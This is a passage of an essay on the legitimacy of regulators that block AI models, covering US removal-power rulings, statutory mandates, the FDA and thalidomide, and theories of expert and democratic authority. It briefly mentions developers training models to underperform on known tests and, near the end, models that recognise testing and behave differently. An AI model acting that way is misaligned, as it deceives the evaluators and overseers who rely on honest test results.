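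"Prevent AI catastrophes" is a clear enough goal, but it is nearly impossible to monitor. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 2 per cent with no regulator or a useless one, and 1 per cent with a good one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82 per cent with a useless regulator (0.98¹⁰) and about 90 per cent with a good one (0.99¹⁰), so ten quiet years are only about 1.1 times as likely under the good regulator. Lawmakers would need more than a century without a catastrophe before the record was three times as likely under a good regulator as under a useless one. Defining a catastrophe precisely, as the FRONTIER Act does with numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, doesn't solve this problem, because catastrophes would still be rare.

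Mistakes in the other direction are just as hard to see, because if the regulator blocks a harmless model, nobody gets to use it and find out it was harmless.

Lawmakers could instead set a standard for what a model can do. A statute might forbid the release of any model that, in a controlled trial, raises the share of novices who complete a specified dangerous laboratory task by more than ten percentage points. A second laboratory could repeat the trial. The legislature could also pay an independent team to retest a random sample of approved and blocked models each year and publish how often it disagreed with the regulator. The retests would show whether the regulator was applying the standard lawmakers chose, though not how many catastrophes it had prevented.

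Such a standard has drawbacks. Trials are slow, developers can train a model to do badly on a known test, and the list of dangerous tasks will go out of date. Still, a committee of non-specialists could understand the goal. So it seems possible to write a clear and monitorable goal for a body that looks for a short list of dangers, but not for one that must keep AI "safe" or "trustworthy" in general. Tucker would leave the broader decisions with politicians.

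### Trustee or agent

People who agree that a regulator's right to block deployments comes from a statute still disagree about who should control the regulator. Some want commissioners whom no politician can dismiss for blocking a deployment, since otherwise the October exception returns. Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that independence lets commissions decide on the merits and the facts, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Others want officials who answer to an elected executive. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complained that protected commissioners could set policy, bring cases and judge disputes "with no meaningful check on their power".

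The Supreme Court settled most of this argument for the United States on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Slaughter and the FTC's other Democrat in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law creating the FTC allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by 6 to 3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld it.

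Chief Justice Roberts reasoned from the clause that gives "the executive Power" to a president. A president can't carry out every law alone, so he needs subordinates, and he can't be responsible for what they do unless he can dismiss them. Roberts quoted James Madison's 1789 phrase "the chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officials to the president and from him to the public. If officials use power badly, voters know whom to blame. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies were ever free of politics, and thought that shielding them from the president often just made them more obedient to Congress.

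Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention a power to dismiss officials. Since 1887, Congress and the presidents who signed its bills had been creating commissions whose members were protected from dismissal without cause. Presidents still had a good deal of influence over these commissions, because they often named the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. Sotomayor accepted that answering to the president was valuable, but she thought continuity and impartiality were valuable too, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them.

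Both opinions rest on a democratic mandate. For Roberts it comes through the president, and for Sotomayor it comes through the statute that Congress passed and a president signed. Sotomayor's position is closer to the mandate view this section began with, because lawmakers chose the protection and judges removed it. Roberts has the stronger argument about blame, since few voters could name an FTC commissioner. But blame is a weaker check on a second-term president, who can't run again, and no president is likely to lose an election over one blocked model.

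Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, gave a reason to doubt that protection from dismissal ever produced neutral experts. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have got his post more through loyalty to the Republican Party than through technical skill, and he had close ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated. His example is a fair warning about appointments, but it is less relevant to dismissal, because a president who can appoint party loyalists could also use the power of dismissal to remove experts.

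### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In a second case that day, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that it is constitutional to require cause for dismissing a governor of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. According to the ruling, she was the first governor a president had tried to dismiss in the bank's 111-year history. The 5 to 4 ruling also required the president to give Cook notice and a chance to answer. She kept her seat while the case continued, and the justices did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify dismissing her.

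The majority relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the First Bank of the United States. The founding generation had put that bank under directors who answered to private shareholders, to keep monetary policy out of politics (summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases. Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

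Majone's argument applies to AI regulators as well as central banks. A government may be tempted to approve a dangerous model before an election, just as it may be tempted to cut interest rates, and a protected body would help with both. But the exception depends on history, and no bank or board of the 1790s regulated anything much like an AI model, so an AI regulator probably can't use it. Sotomayor counted even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, among the bodies whose protection was now in doubt.

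### What a US AI regulator could now be

The Court did not define executive power fully, but it held that an agency uses it when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Ordering a company to withdraw a model is a plain case. The options for Congress look roughly like this:

| Design | Could it block a model itself? | Could its members have protection from dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
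| Agency or department under one head | Yes | No |
| Commission of several members | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Body that only tests, investigates and advises Congress | No | Probably |
| Specialist tribunal outside the ordinary courts, like the Tax Court | Perhaps | The Court left this open |
| Ordinary federal court | Yes, if someone brings a case | Yes, judges hold office for life |

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves suspensions to a judge, fits the last row. But the government would still choose which cases to bring, and the Court treats that choice as executive power. A president friendly to a company could choose never to ask for a suspension.

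It is also unclear whether Congress could protect lower-level officials from dismissal, such as the head of a testing centre inside the Commerce Department. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, noted that *Slaughter* doesn't directly address these officials but makes room for arguments that the president may dismiss them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

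Congress can still restrain a president's control of a commission in some ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and votes by more than a simple majority. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party couldn't act alone. The president could dismiss the other two members, as Trump did at the FTC, but the remaining three couldn't produce four votes, and the Senate could refuse to confirm replacements.

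Such rules do more to protect a licensing body than one that issues recalls. A president who wants an unlicensed model released gains nothing by dismissing members of the licensing body, but he can protect a model already on sale by dismissing enough members of the recall body to stop a vote. The rules can also prevent a licensing body from approving any model, even a safe one.

Congress could still protect commissioners from dismissal in a new AI law and hope that the Court makes another exception. But the Court could strike out the protection and keep the rest of the statute, as it did in earlier cases. Lawmakers who had agreed to a strong blocking power only because independent commissioners would hold it could then have given that power to the president. They could reduce this risk with a clause that ends the power if the Court strikes down the protection.

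None of this binds other countries. A parliament whose constitution has no such rule can still choose between a trustee and an agent.

### Vague statutes in court

A regulator can also lose its mandate in court because the statute is unclear. Under the major questions doctrine, American judges expect clear words from Congress before they accept an agency's claim to an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The agency relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act that let it set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The court ruled six to three that those words were too vague to support a change on that scale.

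An agency that blocked a leading AI model under a general consumer protection law would face the same argument under the major questions doctrine. The company could say that Congress had debated AI bills for years without giving any agency the power to block a model. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 2022, when it noted that Congress had repeatedly rejected climate programs like the one before it. National security orders may be easier to defend, because the justices disagree about how far the doctrine applies to foreign affairs.

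*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) deals with smaller gaps in a statute. For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose a law lets a regulator block the "release" of a dangerous model, and the regulator applies it to a model that only the company's own staff use. A judge would now decide whether that is a release, without deferring to the regulator. The judge would still normally defer to the regulator's findings about what the model did in tests. Congress can also give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate", or by telling it to define a term.

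Supporters of the mandate view have some reason to welcome these rulings. If lawmakers never decided that an agency could block AI models, a court that stops the agency is enforcing the chain of delegation. Gorsuch argued in *Slaughter* that courts should now apply such doctrines more firmly, because vague powers that Congress meant for independent commissions have passed to the president. Justice Kagan had objected in the 2022 case that the doctrine keeps agencies from doing important work that Congress gave them. Her worry is serious for AI because lawmakers can't name in advance every danger that a new model might bring. If they limit a regulator's firm mandate to the dangers they already know, it won't cover new ones, but a statute loose enough to do so may not survive in court.

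### Old statutes and present voters

A mandate can be legally valid and still be weak evidence of what voters want now. In 2018, for example, Congress passed the export act behind the Fable 5 order as part of the annual defence bill, which also covered military pay and weapons purchases. The House members who voted for it had won their seats in 2016, and hardly any of their voters can have been thinking about chatbots. It is therefore a stretch to say that the American people authorised the order through this act.

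Congress's failure to repeal the act is poor evidence of consent, although it is the usual reply, because repeal is harder than enactment. A president who likes a power can veto a bill to remove it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can preserve the power. Gorsuch called this a ratchet, because Congress can give a power away by a simple majority and may need a far larger one to get it back. Congress also can't reserve a right to cancel individual decisions by a vote of one chamber, since the Supreme Court struck down that device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

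A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, deals with much of this. If an AI regulator's blocking power lapsed after four years, a president couldn't preserve it with a veto, and its supporters would need a new majority to renew it. Voters would also get a recent decision about current technology. The drawback, as Majone would expect, is that a company could put off spending on safeguards as the date approached, hoping the power would lapse, and a deadlocked legislature might let it lapse without wanting to.

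Sunset clauses also fail if the government can use the same power under another law. The previous export control law expired in 2001, and presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed the 2018 act. A sunset clause in an AI law would need to prevent the government from using other laws this way.

The legislature can also override a single block. In March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after tests found bladder tumours in rats. It had little choice, because a 1958 law forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals. The public complained loudly, and in November Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the suspension, and it dropped the label in 2000 after researchers concluded that the tumours came from a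 process that doesn't occur in people.

The agency followed the old statute, and elected lawmakers decided that the result was wrong and changed it without abolishing the agency. That is how the mandate view is supposed to work. An AI developer would find eight months a long wait, because rivals might release better models in that time. Congress could also have let the saccharin ban take effect if later studies had supported it. But if Congress overrode a block on a downloadable model and the regulator turned out to be right, nobody could get the copies back.

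## The view that authority comes from expertise

On the expertise view, a regulator has the authority to block an AI system because it can judge the system's dangers better than the company, the legislature or the public can. Congress could vote to keep saccharin on sale, but finding out whether it gave people cancer took laboratory work. Supporters think that dangerous AI models raise the same sort of question, and that the people who can answer it should decide whether to block them.

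### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz's service conception is the best-known account of how knowledge could give someone a right to obedience. Raz chose the name because, on this account, an authority exists to serve the people under it. Under its central claim, the normal justification thesis, A has authority over B if B would probably act better on the reasons B already has by following A's orders than by relying on B's own judgement. A's orders must also rest on those reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains.

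Suppose a hospital manager is thinking of buying Larkspur, the invented assistant that the Model Safety Commission blocked. She has a strong reason not to install software that could help criminals break into the hospital's network. She can try Larkspur for a week, but unlike the commission, she can't pay skilled hackers to attack it thousands of times with its safeguards switched off. She will therefore protect her patients better by following the commission's ruling than by trusting her own impression. This is true whether or not she voted for the legislature or likes the commission.

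The company that built Larkspur is a harder case, because its engineers may know the model better than the commission's testers do. On Raz's theory, a body can have authority over one person and not another, or about viruses and not about hacking, so a company might have no duty to obey a regulator that knows less than it does. But Raz also thought people should distrust their own judgement when they might be biased. The company has a duty not to endanger strangers, but it would lose a year's revenue if it decided that Larkspur was dangerous. A tester who knows somewhat less but has nothing to gain may be the better judge of what that duty requires.

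Raz thought that much of the case for political authority lay in coordination. This argument also supports the authority of a regulator that is no better at judging safety than the companies. Suppose five companies have built similar models, all of them dangerous, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its own model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A regulator with the same error rate, making one judgement about all five, would allow their release only 10 per cent of the time. But it would also keep a safe technology from everybody more often than five companies deciding separately would.

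Raz made an exception for choices that are more important to make for oneself than to get right, such as whom to befriend. An adult's choice of a companion chatbot might be one of these. Helping a stranger make a virus clearly isn't. The service conception therefore supports blocks on models that endanger other people much better than it supports blocks that protect users from themselves.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

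The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for an expert AI regulator. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. The company could normally sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She and her colleagues found the evidence thin. Each time the 60-day review period was about to end, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the period. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve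 damage after long-term use of the drug. She asked Merrell about it, and in May she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors and kept pressing for approval.

In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell dropped its application to sell the drug in the United States in March 1962.

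Kelsey hadn't known that thalidomide caused birth defects. Her expertise was in recognising bad evidence, and that was enough under the statute because Merrell had to show that the drug was safe. If the FDA had been able only to recall drugs, it would have had to prove a danger that hardly anyone suspected until babies were born with defects. But the statute put almost no controls on drugs that companies handed out for research, so Merrell had distributed about 2.5 million tablets to American doctors for "trials", and at least 17 children in the United States were born with defects.

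Public feeling played a part only after the danger had passed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and in June 1962 a Senate committee weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* ran Kelsey's story on its front page. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and in October he signed a much stronger bill, which had passed both chambers without a vote against it.

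The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to show by well-controlled studies that a drug worked. *New Rules for New Drugs*, an article on how AIDS changed drug regulation, points out that nobody had objected to thalidomide for being ineffective. Public anger got the bill through Congress, but its contents came largely from reformers and scientists who had wanted such a rule for years. FDA officials had already moved in that direction. Commissioner George Larrick testified in 1964 that they had considered whether lifesaving drugs worked when judging their safety even before the amendments, since a dictionary definition of "safety" would have ruled out insulin. The Cato Institute, which quotes his testimony, adds that the agency could not demand proof of effectiveness before the amendments.

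### How reputation became power

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the FDA's influence came partly from its formal powers and partly from its reputation for competence and for protecting the public. Doctors relied on its judgement of evidence, and members of Congress hesitated to attack the agency that had kept thalidomide off the American market. Drug companies seldom fought a refusal in court because they knew they would need the agency's approval again.

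The agency could also shape how others thought about medicines. FDA rules issued in 1963 divided human trials into three phases, and companies and regulators around the world now plan research in those terms. Carpenter counted this influence over concepts as a form of power, along with the power to give orders and to keep products off the market.

His account explains why people obeyed the FDA. On Raz's theory, whether they should have obeyed depends on whether the FDA really had expertise, and a reputation for expertise is only a belief that it did. *New Rules for New Drugs* argues that the image of the heroic Kelsey sustained drug regulation until the AIDS crisis, and that officials learned from it to be cautious, since there were "no prizes for government employees who said yes". An agency that wants to protect such a reputation may delay good drugs.

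The FDA's history counters the objection that new expert bodies would know too little to deserve their power. In 1960 the agency had only seven full-time physicians reviewing drugs. It became the leading judge of drug evidence after Congress gave it the power to refuse applications, because companies that wanted approval had to produce the evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, sees getting companies to produce this evidence as one of the agency's most useful functions, since drugs were once as opaque as AI systems are today.

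### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer authority from knowledge, and he calls this the expert/boss fallacy. To anyone who claims power over others because of superior knowledge, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that a doctor may know what is best for a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never given a regulator this kind of consent.

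He supports this with an example from religion. Suppose one church has the correct view of how people should live. If knowledge were enough for authority, its leaders could rule everyone else, including people who reasonably doubt that the church is right. Estlund concludes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, leaving out only those that are crazy or vicious. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), he added that educated people may share biases that nobody has yet identified. A citizen can reasonably doubt that experts should rule without proving that such a bias exists. With AI, she might notice that many testers used to work for the companies they test, or that many chose the job because they already feared a catastrophe.

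The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar objection to Raz, using the example of a financial adviser. A client who followed the adviser's instructions would be richer, but the adviser has no right to demand that she follow them. Raz's defenders can answer that people are free not to pursue money, so the instructions are only advice for those who do. This answer works well for dangerous models, since a company isn't free to disregard whether its product kills strangers.

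The best reply to Estlund gives up part of the expertise view. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. He rejects the first claim for political rule in general, but thinks there is often some reason to prefer experts when filling an office. In one of his examples, citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease. If obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to fulfil that duty, the scientist may have authority over them. In the same way, a legislature could forbid the release of models that help novices make viruses, and testers could have authority over whether a particular model does so. The testers' authority would then come from the legislature and cover only this task, which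 answers Estlund's question about who made them boss.

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends rule by expert institutions within their own fields, with authority that comes from their knowledge and doesn't depend on a legislature. She imagines merging the US weather service with the federal disaster agency, so that forecasters' findings would automatically trigger emergency powers. An AI testing laboratory could have a similar power if its test results took a model off the market without any politician having to decide. To keep citizens included, Jeffrey would have such institutions give people several ways to comply. A laboratory might let a company choose between repairing a model, restricting who can use it and withdrawing it.

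Jeffrey also argues that non-experts broadly agree on who the scientific experts are but disagree about who is wise in morals or politics. That is only partly true of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, but they disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, so a citizen can't tell from their credentials which of them to follow. This matters because, as Viehoff argues, following an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the question themselves. Experts are easier to identify when the question is narrower. Hinton and LeCun would probably agree, for example, about whether a given model had just broken into a test network.

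The philosopher Jason Brennan responds to Estlund by arguing that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, even if expertise entitles nobody to it. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post about his argument, describes it as a reason to keep uninformed and irrational voters from voting. Whether or not it succeeds for elections, the argument has some force against AI companies. A company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on millions of people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably ask what gives the company the right to do so. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company, but it doesn't establish who should make it.

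### Why people who agree on the science can disagree on a block

Even a perfect test of a model could not settle whether to block it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm if people release a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit they lose if they block a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, because the block wastes the benefit only if the model was safe. Blocking is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

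*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be 9 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as large, the threshold is 1 per cent. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the testers' estimate that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, but Ana thinks the harm would be 9 times the benefit and Ben thinks it would be 99 times.

| | Harm compared with benefit | Threshold | Expected cost of release at *p* = 5% | Expected cost of a block at *p* = 5% | Better choice |
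|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 times | 10% | 0.45*B* | 0.95*B* | Release |
| Ben | 99 times | 1% | 4.95*B* | 0.95*B* | Block |

More testing could settle Ana and Ben's disagreement, but only if it moved the estimate below 1 per cent or above 10 per cent. Economists and epidemiologists can help estimate *H* and *B*, but they can't say how many cured patients would make up for a given risk of a mass killing. European governments have faced this kind of dispute over genetically modified crops, which many opposed after the EU's own scientists had found no safety problem.

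The economist David Henderson drew a radical conclusion from the same point about medicines, arguing in Econlib (2016) that people are the experts on their own trade-offs between risks and that the FDA's scientists are "rank amateurs". A reader, Thomas Hutcheson, replied that he knew almost nothing about the risks of millions of possible drugs, so he was happy to delegate much of the decision. Both have a point when the risk falls on the person who takes the drug. But if a model helps a terrorist, the victims may never have used it, so no user's personal trade-off can settle how much risk is acceptable. Somebody has to choose one threshold for everyone, which is the kind of choice about values that Tucker would leave to elected lawmakers.

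Once lawmakers have chosen a threshold, disagreement among experts often doesn't change the decision. If half the testers estimate the risk at 2 per cent and the other half at 8 per cent, the body would block the system under a 1 per cent threshold and allow its release under a 10 per cent threshold, whichever half is right. The disagreement would matter only if the threshold fell between the two estimates.

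A short suspension is also much easier to justify than a permanent block. Suppose a delay loses a tenth of the benefit and lets testers find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. A delay is then justified if the probability of danger is above 0.1*B* / (0.1*B* + *H*), which is about 1.1 per cent for Ana and 0.1 per cent for Ben. At 5 per cent, both would choose to wait. Real tests are never that conclusive, but the example suggests that an expert body can more easily defend a suspension that provides information than a ban based on a guess.

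### Can anyone test these models well enough?

Testers in 2026 could often show that a model was dangerous, but not that it was safe. If a tester gets a model to break into a network, the finding is hard to dispute. If 3,000 attempts all fail, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. A million such attempts by the public could still succeed up to about 1,000 times, and somebody may think of an attack that the testers didn't try.

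Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that "the tests don't exist yet". She meant that nobody could say when they had tested a model enough to call it safe. She gave the example of the Fable 5 order. Anthropic said that rival models could do the same things, but no neutral party could settle whether that was true.

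General-purpose models are especially hard to test. The FDA and a drug company agree in advance on what a trial will measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks. The AI Now Institute doubts that this method suits a model with thousands of possible uses, and suggests it would work better for particular applications.

The shortage of proof is a bigger problem for licences than for recalls, since a body that orders recalls needs to find only one serious danger. No model would qualify for a licence that required proof of safety. In practice the regulator would have to license any model that passed a fixed list of tests, and the public might take the licence as a stronger assurance than it was.

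Most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to industry, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The Commerce Department's testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. METR, a nonprofit and one of the best-known independent testers, depends on the companies for early access to models and receives computing credits from them. Testers who could lose access have some reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be. The government also struggles to hire its own experts. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, contrasts a researcher earning $1.5 million in industry with a government post that pays $150,000, and reports that much of the centre's technical staff has left. Hatheway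 and Mukunda were arguing for stronger oversight and had no reason to play these problems down, but the dependence on voluntary access is hard to dispute.

On Raz's account, a body that can't test a model has little claim to authority over it. However, the philosopher Fabienne Peter reads Raz as requiring that an authority either have expertise or be prepared to defer to it. A commerce secretary who knows nothing about AI could therefore qualify by following good advice. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary ignore the advice, and if the secretary did, a block under the Act would have a weaker claim to rest on expertise.

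### Licensed private verifiers

One proposed remedy is to let private firms do the testing under a government licence. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argued in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI, while industry standards bodies lack democratic authority. Under their proposal, governments would decide what results they want, such as a low rate of fraudulent payments, and license private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invent better tests, and they could pay salaries that a government can't. Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, both companies that the system would regulate.

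By June 2026 Hadfield was promoting a version of this idea in the draft bill that became the FRONTIER Act. As she described the draft in the Washington Examiner, the Commerce Department's testing centre would set the acceptable level of risk with help from other agencies and outside experts, and private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This division of work is sensible because the verifiers estimate the danger, a public body chooses the threshold and a judge decides whether to block the model.

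The proposal works best where governments can observe results. A bank regulator can count fraudulent payments and take away the licence of a verifier that misses too many. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so the government would have to check the verifiers by retesting some of the models itself, which would require much of the expertise it wanted the verifiers to provide.

Companies may also choose verifiers who go easy on them. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps only a little, since a company can hire a different verifier the next year. The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis favours would face similar pressure.

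An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that different rules can reduce this problem. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported what happened when they changed this for about half of a group of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could require the same arrangement for AI verifiers, though the rechecks would be harder because the danger of a model is much harder to measure than pollution.

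### Capture and the design of boards

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms or politicians it should be independent of. Expert bodies are especially vulnerable because they need people who understand the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, which Mukunda blames on Boeing's lobbying for a more relaxed regulator. An AI agency would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way. An official who trained with a company's engineers and hopes to work with them again may come to see risks as they do, so capture can happen without bribery.

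The usual reply is that good rules for a board can prevent this. Congress could bar members from owning shares in AI companies or joining one for several years after they leave, and could reserve seats for people from outside the industry. Each rule has a drawback when a handful of firms employ so much of the talent. A ban on everyone with recent industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. It would make more sense to let these people test models and give evidence, but let only members without those ties vote on whether to block a deployment.

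Rules about conflicts of interest do less to stop capture by politicians. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the members of a board that orders blocks. Mukunda concludes that building a non-partisan agency guided by expertise is now "functionally impossible". He also warns that, under a new personnel policy, the government could fire a technical employee for finding a favoured company's model unsafe. His conclusion is too pessimistic about bodies that only test models and advise Congress, because the law can probably still protect their members from dismissal. Congress could put the testers in such a body and require it to publish its findings before officials decide whether to block a model. A president could still overrule the testers, but people would notice.

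The FDA's handling of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, shows what publicity of this kind can do. In November 2020 the agency consulted an outside committee, and none of the eleven voting members accepted the company's one successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. Three committee members resigned, and congressional investigators criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling it.

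## The view that authority comes from public backing

Defenders of public backing hold that a body has the right to block an AI system only if the public, or at least the part of the public at risk, supports its having that power. They don't think a sound statute and a good laboratory are enough, because a regulator can have both without the support of the people who live with its decisions.

This view combines a moral claim, that people who bear a risk should authorise whoever decides about it, with a practical claim, that firms and politicians will defund, ignore or overrule a regulator that lacks public support. Either could be true without the other. A dictator has practical reasons to keep the public content, and an obscure regulator might survive for decades because few people had heard of it.

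### Who should authorise a risk

In the winter of 1976–77, a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported on genetic research at Harvard and MIT. It made a strong moral claim, that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks" (quoted in Park and Thacher, *Dealing With Experts*, 1977). A statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) made a weaker claim: "Those at risk must be involved in making the choice." A regulator can involve people by listening to them and then ignoring what they say, whereas requiring their acceptance lets them refuse the risk.

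This moral claim is closer to the usual argument for voting than to its model, a patient's consent to surgery in Estlund's example. The argument for voting is that when one decision must apply to everybody, the people it affects should have a fair share in making it. Nobody could ask every hospital patient whom Larkspur might endanger, and if each of them had a veto, one objector could keep any product off the market. So the public has to decide collectively, and a patient on the losing side hasn't consented as a surgical patient does.

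The moral claim does not necessarily support strict AI regulation. An informed public might accept more risk than the regulator's scientists would, perhaps because it wanted new medicines sooner. On this view, the regulator would have to respect that choice.

The practical claim is a prediction, and the history of the Federal Trade Commission offers some support for it. In 1978 the commission proposed to restrict television advertising to young children. Broadcasters and food companies lobbied hard against the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial mocked the commission as a "national nanny". Congress let the commission's funding lapse, which closed it briefly in 1980, and passed a law that stopped the plan. The role of public opinion is hard to judge, since the companies would have lobbied anyway, but legislators would have taken a bigger risk by closing a popular agency.

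### Winning recognition

Abiri treats legitimacy as recognition by an audience, so his proposals apply mainly to the practical claim. He writes mostly about companies whose AI systems determine what people can say, see or obtain. A body that blocks those systems also needs recognition, and his three principles apply to it fairly easily.

Under the principle of integration, Abiri wants officials and companies to make important rules through institutions and procedures that people already regard as authoritative, such as a legislature, an agency's public rule-making or an industry code supervised by a regulator. The rules would come up for amendment on a schedule, and anybody could petition for a change and expect an answer. He also suggests that representative panels of citizens could help write a public "constitution" for an AI model, which auditors could then compare with the model's behaviour.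 Under this principle, the Model Safety Commission would adopt its definition of a dangerous model in public before it tested Larkspur.

Familiarity means giving reasons people can follow. A body would publish a plain-language rulebook in one permanent place, log every change and explain any that altered the balance between competing aims. The commission could then tell the public which rule Larkspur had broken without publishing instructions for breaking into a hospital. The White House's framework for reviewing models fails this test because it is secret.

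Abiri uses "contestation" to mean a "credible second look", with short published deadlines, by someone impartial who has full access to the evidence and the power to correct a mistake. He says silence should not count as a refusal, but under the AI Kill Switch Act it would count as one after five days.

Fu, Xu and Zhang found that people in China regarded government policies as more legitimate when the policies had an orderly legal form, even for online censorship and even without independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. A government can evidently gain recognition for a power that the public never authorised, so recognition may not track the moral claim. Abiri, who cites the study, warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that change nothing.

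Some evidence suggests that AI oversight is weak in the areas he wants to strengthen. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Public justification and people's ability to challenge decisions were under strain more consistently than the power to correct or stop a system. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, which Rost offers only as hypotheses. Rost also doubts that disclosure will do much for the most capable models. If a company published the method behind its sentencing software, any statistician could check it. But some recent models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so even if a regulator published all its test results, the public wouldn't know whether to believe them.

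### The Cambridge review

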